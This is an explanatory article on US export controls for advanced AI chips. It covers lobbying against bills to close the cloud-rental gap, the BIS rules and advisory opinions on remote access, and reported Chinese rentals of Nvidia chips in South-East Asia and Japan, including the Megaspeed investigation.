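# Tech lobbying and the failed bills to stop China renting banned US AI chips: the AP's finding and what followed

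## What the Associated Press reported

The United States forbids the sale of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, but for years US law let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. On 29 October 2025 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, reported that US lawmakers had tried four times since September 2024 to stop such rentals. All four attempts failed, the latest in September 2025.

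Garance Burke, Dake Kang and Byron Tau reported in *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (2025) that the failed proposals had set off "a flurry of activity from more than 100 lobbyists" who worked for technology companies and their trade associations and were "trying to weigh in". The figure came from lobbying disclosure reports, the quarterly filings in which US lobbyists name their clients and the bills they worked on. The article came out the day before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Technology sales were among the hardest issues between them.

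### Chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Training means passing large amounts of text or images through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Nvidia, a California company, designs the best-known AI chips.

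By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A strong chip of the early 2020s performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use, so one chip would take about 475 years. Two thousand chips wired together to share the work would take about three months. A company that wants to train a large model therefore needs a data centre full of chips, and a handful of smuggled ones would be far too few.

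The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on exporting such chips. It deals with "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. The exporter's application states the item, quantity, buyer and intended use, and BIS can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. A controlled AI chip is one powerful enough to need a licence before anyone may send it to China. If BIS refuses every application for a chip, the licence requirement works as a ban.

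The government can also loosen its policy without changing the law. In August 2025 Trump announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, noted that the deal might conflict with the Constitution, which prohibits federal taxes on exports, and with a federal statute that prohibits BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Washington was allowing Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case, while Congress was preparing to block sales of Blackwell, the generation after it, for at least 18 months.

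### Renting instead of buying

Cloud rental is paying to use computers in someone else's data centre over a network. The basic form is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A customer opens an account, chooses the type and number of chips, uploads data and code, runs the training job and downloads the finished model. The provider owns the chips throughout and pays for the building, power and cooling. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, two of the big American providers, both run data centres in many countries.

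No chip crosses a border in such a deal, and BIS did not treat the sale of cloud computing as an export, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

Critics call this gap a loophole. Burke and colleagues first attributed the word to the lawmakers ("what they called a glaring loophole"), but later in the article they used "the cloud services loophole" as their own description. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to "close a loophole in U.S. export control law". A press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), called the loophole "critical".

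The rentals were "perfectly legal", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that also uses the word "loophole". They were legal even when the data centre was in the United States. "Loophole" implies that the controls should have covered rental all along and that Chinese customers were dodging them, and some of the customers may well have seen it that way. "Cloud rental" and "remote access" (using a chip over a network from another location) describe the same activity without that judgement.

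### The investigation behind the finding

The AP article opens with the cloud finding and returns to it for a few paragraphs in the middle, but most of the rest is about surveillance. Burke and colleagues' main claim is that five US administrations, Republican and Democratic, let American firms supply technology to China's police, other state bodies and surveillance industry, and at times "actively helped" them do it. They were building on a September 2025 investigation in which the Associated Press (2025) found that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state".

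In 1989, the Chinese government killed hundreds and possibly thousands of people while suppressing the Tiananmen protests. The United States responded by restricting exports of "crime control and detection" equipment, which largely stopped sales of helmets, shields, batons and restraints to Chinese authorities. US regulators once warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China. But they broadly permitted sales of routers, servers and software to Chinese police. The rules restricted fingerprint recognition systems, but American firms could still sell the equipment that processed, stored and compared the prints.

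Some officials also promoted the trade. The US Commercial Service, which is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS, helps American firms export. For more than a decade it put US vendors in touch with Chinese security agencies. In 2004 it invited American companies to exhibit at a Chinese security exposition, and in 2007 the department ran a $35 webinar on selling to China's security market. In 2010 the State Department warned of police surveillance and the detention of activists in its human rights report. That same year the US ambassador led a trade mission to Xinjiang, the far-western region where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after deadly unrest.

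The AP reported that attempts to tighten the surveillance rules failed repeatedly. Lawmakers introduced bills in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013 to bring newer policing technology under the post-Tiananmen restrictions, but none became law. In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling biometric devices, then ran out of time before the next administration took over. Kevin Wolf, who then ran the department's export controls, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016, but colleagues told him it was too complicated. Wolf himself found the rule difficult because cameras and facial recognition software are everyday goods, and 99 percent of their uses are "perfectly benign". The department proposed an updated version near the end of Joe Biden's presidency. It stalled after businesses objected, including the US Chamber of Commerce, which warned in a filing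 that firms would lose harmless customers.

A proposal to restrict technology sales can fail because of drafting problems or a change of government, as well as industry pressure. Burke and colleagues do not say which of these applied to the four attempts to restrict cloud rental.

The reporters made dozens of open-records requests, reviewed lobbying disclosures and hundreds of pages of congressional testimony, and conducted dozens of interviews. The interviewees included politicians, former federal officials, and executives from the US and China, some still in their posts. Burke worked from San Francisco and Washington, Kang from Beijing, and Tau from Washington. AWS did not respond on the record to questions about cloud rental. The White House and the Commerce and State departments did not respond to repeated requests for comment, so the article has no official explanation of why the attempts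 failed.

The wider series, "Made in America, Watched Worldwide" (Overseas Press Club, *How I Did it*), won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. *AP, Reuters, Minnesota Star Tribune among Pulitzer winners for 2025 work* (Peltz, 2026) lists among the series' stories a look at how Washington let tech companies and Beijing skirt rules on items such as advanced chips, which fits the October article. The jury's citation (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Dake Kang, Garance Burke, Byron Tau, Aniruddha Ghosal and Yael Grauer*, 2026) praises the investigation of surveillance tools and doesn't mention cloud rental or lobbying. The prize is a good reason to trust the reporters' general care, but it adds little support for the specific claim about the four proposals.

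### What the article leaves out

Burke and colleagues do not list the four attempts. The article does not make clear whether these were four different bills, amendments to other bills or one text that its sponsors kept reintroducing, although the singular in "the proposal failed" suggests the last. The reporters do not name any of the 100-odd lobbyists or explain how they counted a person who appeared in several filings.

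They also do not show which side each lobbyist took. "Trying to weigh in" could describe a lobbyist who opposed the proposal, sought an exemption for a client or supported it. The article's only spending figure, hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades, covers lobbyists who listed key bills on trade with China "among other issues", so it does not isolate spending on the cloud proposals.

After discussing the lobbyists, the AP article starts a new paragraph with "The result:" and reports the four failures. Most readers will take this to mean that the lobbying caused them. A little later the reporters make the general point openly, writing that Washington's reluctance to act reflects "the tremendous wealth and power of the tech industry". They may be right, but their evidence on cloud rental is that lobbyists reported working on the proposals and that the proposals failed, which doesn't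 show that one caused the other.

At least one reprint made a stronger claim about the lobbying. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast ran the Associated Press article as *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (2025), with a line under the headline stating that tech companies had "successfully lobbied against restrictions", a phrase that does not appear in the body of the article.

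### How a bill passes, and how it fails

"Failed" can also mean several things in Congress. A member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and it goes to the committee responsible for the subject. For export controls, that is the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. The committee can amend the bill, send it to the full chamber or ignore it, and most bills never leave committee. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can block a bill there. The Senate majority leader also largely decides which bills the full Senate considers.

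Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs it into law or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when each two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors must start again. The first Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS control chip rental as it controls exports, passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, so its supporters needed a new bill in 2025. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

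Lawmakers try to pass other measures by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding to the NDAA a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes the news outlet Politico. Congressional leaders can drop a measure while they negotiate the final text, so a proposal can fail without any member having voted against it.

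The House passed the current Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Tang's AP report of 16 November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), mentioned no Senate vote on the bill. The same day, BIS issued its own rule, which restricts much of China's rental of banned US AI chips.

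## How a company could rent a chip it may not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled AI chip could rent one in a third country, usually without anyone in the deal needing a US licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rules on which goods need a licence and for whom, apply mainly when an item moves or changes hands. BIS distinguishes three such events.

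The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Releasing source code or technology (know-how, such as designs and manuals) to a foreigner inside the United States also counts. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of a US-regulated item from one foreign country to another, according to the BIS website. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer (in-country) as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country.

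These rules apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment.

### One rental, step by step

Suppose an American company ships a server with eight Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The shipment is lawful, either because exports there need no licence or because BIS has granted one. The data centre's owner is Malaysian and has no Chinese parent. The owner rents the server for three months to a company in Shanghai, which has no military customers and wants to train a commercial AI model.

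| Step | What crosses a border | Position under the EAR before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The server travels to Malaysia | The server | Export (or reexport, if it comes from a third country such as Taiwan) |
| The owner installs it and offers it for rent | Nothing | No event |
| The Shanghai company opens an account | Login details | No event, unless the owner also sends controlled software or technical help |
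| The company uploads data and code | The company's own files, from China to Malaysia | No event, unless the files contain US-controlled technology |
| The training job runs | Nothing | No event, as BIS applied the rules to ordinary commercial customers |
| The company downloads the finished model | The model's parameters, from Malaysia to China | No licence before 2025; from January 2025 BIS had a rule for the largest models but never enforced it |

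For commercial rentals, BIS did not treat the start of a training job as an in-country transfer. An ordinary reader might well have done so, because a new party begins using the chip, and a change of end user counts as a transfer. BIS relied on a distinction between goods and services that it had drawn in 2009.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 someone wrote to BIS to ask how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, in which a customer runs programs on a loosely connected group of machines. The writer described companies that stored customers' data or ran programs for them but could not see what the programs did.

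The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter that explains how the rules apply to a particular set of facts. It concluded that supplying computing capacity was a service that the EAR did not cover, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. If the provider also sent the user software or manuals that were not publicly available, that could be an export.

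BIS then considered the results of the computing, which do go to the customer. It reasoned that the provider would not normally be their exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a foreign customer could not be the exporter either. When a foreign customer used an American data centre, it was therefore unclear who, if anyone, had the exporter's duty to check whether the results needed a licence.

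BIS also told the writer that a provider need not ask about its customers' nationality.

BIS already let companies ship certain computers abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The opinion left that condition in place for individual machines, but the condition did not apply to cloud systems that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. So even in 2009 BIS could restrict remote access by attaching a condition to hardware exports, and it returned to this method in 2025 and 2026.

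BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. The software in question was encryption software that some foreign governments could not receive without a licence. BIS said those governments could use it on a server in the United States, because the user sends in data and gets processed data back while the software stays there. Later, the same distinction between using a product and receiving it applied to AI chips.

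The opinions were narrower than their later importance suggests. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes them as specific to their facts, concerned with providers more than customers, and never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. It was also interpreting its own regulations nine years before Congress passed ECRA, so the 2009 opinion can't settle how much power BIS has under that law. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, says that BIS has "no authority to require a license" for remote access, which is a broader claim than anything BIS wrote in 2009 or 2014.

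The question mattered much more once BIS began restricting AI chips. In October 2022 it required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China. A year later it wrote that it was "concerned" that Chinese customers might get the equivalent of a supercomputer through cloud rental, and that it was still considering a regulatory response, according to *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The article takes this to mean that the chip rules of the time did not cover rental.

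### Buying through a subsidiary abroad

BIS treated purchases differently. Suppose the Shanghai company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, which builds its own data centre and orders the same server. The shipping route is the same as before, but the seller now needs a licence because the Shanghai company owns the buyer.

BIS introduced this requirement on 17 November 2023. It covers buyers anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US export rules' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. In 2025 BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where the controls did not apply.

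For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new part of the regulations as part of a much larger rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that companies began to doubt the older requirement when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the larger rule.

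BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences, but said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other equipment containing the chips.

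None of this affected the original rental, because the server's Malaysian owner had no Chinese parent, so the headquarters test did not cover the sale, and the later rental was a service. A Chinese group could therefore fail to get a licence for chips in its own Malaysian data centre and still rent identical ones from a Malaysian-owned firm.

### Rentals that already needed a licence

In its 2009 opinion, BIS noted that a "US person", which includes American companies and citizens, needs a licence for any service it knows will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applies even if the service involves no controlled goods. For instance, an American cloud company could not knowingly rent computers to a missile programme in one of those countries without a licence.

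"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider can't escape liability by avoiding proof. But BIS did not require providers to investigate every customer, and many providers couldn't see what their customers were running.

BIS extended this approach to AI in May 2025. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the agency presented as an update to its earlier opinions, warned that training models for companies headquartered in China could need a licence. The warning covered sellers that supply chips to a foreign cloud provider, parties that transfer chips already in such a provider's possession, and US persons who support the training. It applied only if the party knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

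Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* identifies operators of foreign data centres with Chinese clients as the firms most affected. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to US-controlled goods, if they trained models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. A data-centre business that needs new Nvidia chips every few years may well have worried more about this than about a fine.

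The policy statement did not stop ordinary commercial rental. A provider training a shopping or translation model for a Chinese company would normally not know of any weapons or intelligence use. The knowledge test is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a military user may adopt one long after the rental ends. Baker McKenzie concluded in January 2026 that BIS had "not broadly regulated mere remote access", though it noted the 2025 warning as a qualification.

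### Identifying cloud customers

BIS had tried another approach in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), grew out of an executive order of 19 January 2021 aimed at hackers who rent American servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Secretary could also have used "special measures" to prohibit or put conditions on business with particular customers or countries.

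The proposal would have reversed much of the relaxed position that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took in 2009, when it told providers they need not ask about nationality. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024. The proposal was not binding, and even a final version would have left a large gap. It was aimed at US providers and their resellers, so an independent Malaysian company renting out its own servers would apparently have fallen outside it. Identifying customers also doesn't by itself prevent rentals, since a provider may know that its customer is Chinese and still be free to serve it.

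### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allied countries and territories and for smaller orders elsewhere.

The important change for rental was that BIS began to control the weights of the largest models. Weights are essentially a model's parameters, and they make up most of what a customer keeps after a training job. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips. If the Shanghai company trained one of the largest models in Malaysia, downloading its weights to China would be a reexport, and BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.

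The control started at 10²⁶ training operations, about 17 times what the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs. To reach that threshold, a customer would need 16,000 chips of the same speed for about six months. The control did not cover renting chips to train a smaller model or to run a finished one.

BIS also exempted models whose developers publish the weights, along with closed models less capable than the best published one. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models and might have avoided the control for those models by continuing to do so.

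BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that should lead a company to ask questions before going ahead, but did not make the rental itself an export. If a cloud provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer with headquarters outside the allied group, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the model's weights would be exported to a restricted destination without a licence. If that happened, the provider might have helped to break the law. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

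Sheppard Mullin described this as a "presumption" that certain rentals would lead to an unauthorised export. BIS's wording was a little weaker, since a red flag means a provider should inquire further, not that a violation has been established. The effect on large training jobs might have been much the same, because few providers would want to train a huge model for a Chinese customer after BIS had warned that they might be aiding a violation.

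The exception for allied countries limited rental more directly. To receive chips without a licence, a buyer there had to certify that, unless BIS approved, it would not rent them out to train models for companies from outside the group if those models were above the threshold. BIS was controlling a service by attaching a condition to the sale of hardware, as it had done before 2009 with remote users of exported computers.

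### What non-enforcement reopened

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS called the rule burdensome and damaging to relations with dozens of countries, and promised a replacement.

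The Sheppard Mullin article compared this to throwing away an old toaster before buying a new one. It argued that without the rule, chips a data centre had lawfully obtained could be used for AI development in China, and that the cloud loophole "has been reopened". "Reopened" is slightly too strong, because nobody had yet had to comply with the new limits on rental and so the gap had never closed. The weapons and military-intelligence controls also remained, and BIS issued its warning about them on the same day.

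The replacement took 18 months. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the announcement only told the public how it would use its discretion.

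From May 2025 until BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, the control on model weights remained in the regulations, but BIS told its officials to ignore it. In practice, the old position on rental still applied. As the law firm Wiley summarised it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same equipment would need a licence.

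### Selling the H200 and renting something stronger

On 15 January 2026, three days after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

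BIS decided which chips qualified for case-by-case review partly by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and had to move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory, so the H200 qualified but the B200 did not.

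The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and that it would ship no more than half as much of a product's computing power to China and Macau as it had shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export. The exporter also had to confirm that the chips were not for military or weapons use.

BIS included remote users in these conditions. The application had to list every intended cloud customer located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a parent company there. For a Chinese cloud company with thousands of domestic customers, that list could be very long. The buyer also had to screen customers to keep out prohibited users. If it rented out the chips, it could not share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agreed.

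In early 2026 a Shanghai company could apply to import H200s into China, and BIS would consider the application on its merits. BIS would still presume that it should refuse if the company's Malaysian subsidiary wanted the same chips, or if the company itself wanted to import B200s. But the company could rent B200s from an unrelated Malaysian data centre without a licence, provided that nobody involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The January rule did not require the Malaysian owner to give BIS a list of its remote users, although its chips had more than twice the computing power of the H200s for which a Chinese buyer had to provide one.

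## Who rented the chips, and how much

Chinese companies and universities rented chips they could not buy, and by 2026 the largest reported deals covered tens of thousands of chips each. The evidence comes from Chinese procurement records, press investigations and rough outside estimates.

### Requests in procurement documents

Public bodies in China often publish a tender when they want to buy something, and later a notice naming the supplier. A tender alone shows only that the buyer wanted the service.

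Two of the AP's examples come from such documents. SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company that works with AI, sought access to data analytics services on AWS and Microsoft Azure. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed research institute that works on encryption and other sensitive technologies, sought $280,000 worth of Azure OpenAI services. The AP did not report that either received the services.

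Neither request was clearly for AI chips. Data analytics can run on ordinary processors. Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that sells access to OpenAI's finished models. Customers send in text, get text back and pay by the token. They never receive the model itself, unlike a company that trains its own model on rented chips.

The AP's other examples concern video surveillance. Dahua and Hikvision, China's two largest surveillance companies, use AWS to offer camera networks abroad, according to their marketing material. The US sanctioned both in 2019 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Hikvision also advertised that customers could run its video platform, HikCentral, on Azure. Storing camera footage takes disks and ordinary servers, and the article does not link either company to controlled AI chips.

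Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision or working with it to serve others. AWS did not respond on the record. OpenAI said that Microsoft's policies governed OpenAI's models on Azure and that OpenAI did not support access from China. This does not rule out sales by Microsoft. Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* that Chinese businesses could use OpenAI's models by signing up for Azure. The AP was right that Chinese companies could train models on rented chips, but none of the customers it named is a clear example of a company that did.

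Reuters had found better examples a year earlier, when it reviewed Chinese tender documents and identified at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries (summarised by SiliconANGLE, 2024). Reuters was careful not to imply that all of them had gained access. Its list, which ThePrint carried, has a heading for entities "accessing or expressing interest in accessing" US chips.

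Shenzhen University is the clearest case. It spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia's A100 chip and its successor, the H100, neither of which it could legally import. Yunda Technology arranged the account, according to the Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, the money would rent only eight chips for about five weeks.

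Zhejiang Lab, a research institute building its own language model, planned to spend a similar amount on AWS. It never made the purchase and did not explain why, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Sichuan University bought 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens through a local supplier, which again gave access to a finished model.

The largest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. VOA reported that a company in Hefei, China, fulfilled the tender, but the cloud provider remained unknown. The servers may not have been American-owned or even outside China, because Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until October 2022.

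Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering to rent Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

### Large deals in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan

Private companies do not usually publish tenders, so most of what the public knows about the large deals comes from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources.

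The Wall Street Journal traced one deal from Nvidia to the final user. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks of them to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so INF Tech got access to about 2,300.

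INF Tech was not on the US Entity List, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* treats the arrangement as legal. The chips were in Jakarta and INF Tech used them over a network, although PC Gamer's summary of the investigation said they had "made their way to China".

In March 2026 the Journal reported a much larger plan. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would use 500 racks in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200 chips worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Aivres was again the supplier, and another company, Aolani Cloud, would own and run the equipment. Aolani had already been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

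Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. If ByteDance was paying for most of it, the rental would look much more like a purchase, which would have needed a licence. Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with export controls. The March reports describe a plan, so they do not show that all 36,000 chips went into service. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

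Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

No chip count for Alibaba has been made public. Alibaba and ByteDance have both trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, which TechSpot says belong to non-Chinese operators. A data-centre executive in Singapore told reporters this was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while complying with the rules.

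In some deals, one company owns the chips and another, the landlord, provides the building and power. ByteDance was the largest customer of DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025). Oracle, an American cloud company, was about to lease DayOne's site on the Indonesian island of Batam. That does not show that ByteDance would use Oracle's chips there, and a landlord's customer list is generally little evidence of who is renting which chips.

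Researchers compare deals like these in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts a B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The last column below applies the figure to the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and assumes the same speed per H100-equivalent.

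| Renter and location | B200 chips | H100-equivalents | Time to train the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | 30 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | 5 days |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 | 2 days |

Real training runs would take longer, because chips in very large clusters sit idle more of the time while others finish their work. Even so, the ByteDance cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, in little more than a month. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account was on a far smaller scale.

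### Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, of doing more than renting. It split off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found from trade records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary soon acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company; Tom's Hardware identifies the branch as Aivres. Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 reportedly total between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion and include more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

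Part of Megaspeed's business was apparently ordinary rental. Its customers included Alibaba, according to Thairath Online, and its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The New York Times noted that this was "not necessarily illegal". On those facts alone, Megaspeed was doing what Indosat did for INF Tech.

US investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is really a Chinese company. If it is, its suppliers would have needed licences to sell it the chips, even if none were smuggled out of Malaysia.

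Megaspeed allegedly smuggled chips into China without a licence. According to a summary by Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not match the chips running in its known data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, says Bloomberg's reporting suggests a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia. The missing chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in data centres unknown to the reporters. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

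Officials have released few details. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 into "potential export control violations". In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised action over any criminal conduct "that may have occurred" but did not say which allegations the evidence supported.

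The departments said they were commenting on an open investigation because of the public attention. *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (CNA, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A credible count could do a lot to settle the smuggling question, though it would not show who controls the company.

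On 23 November BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not say that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS may therefore have been worried about Megaspeed's customers as well as its shipments, but the published reason does not mention rental.

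### Estimates of the total

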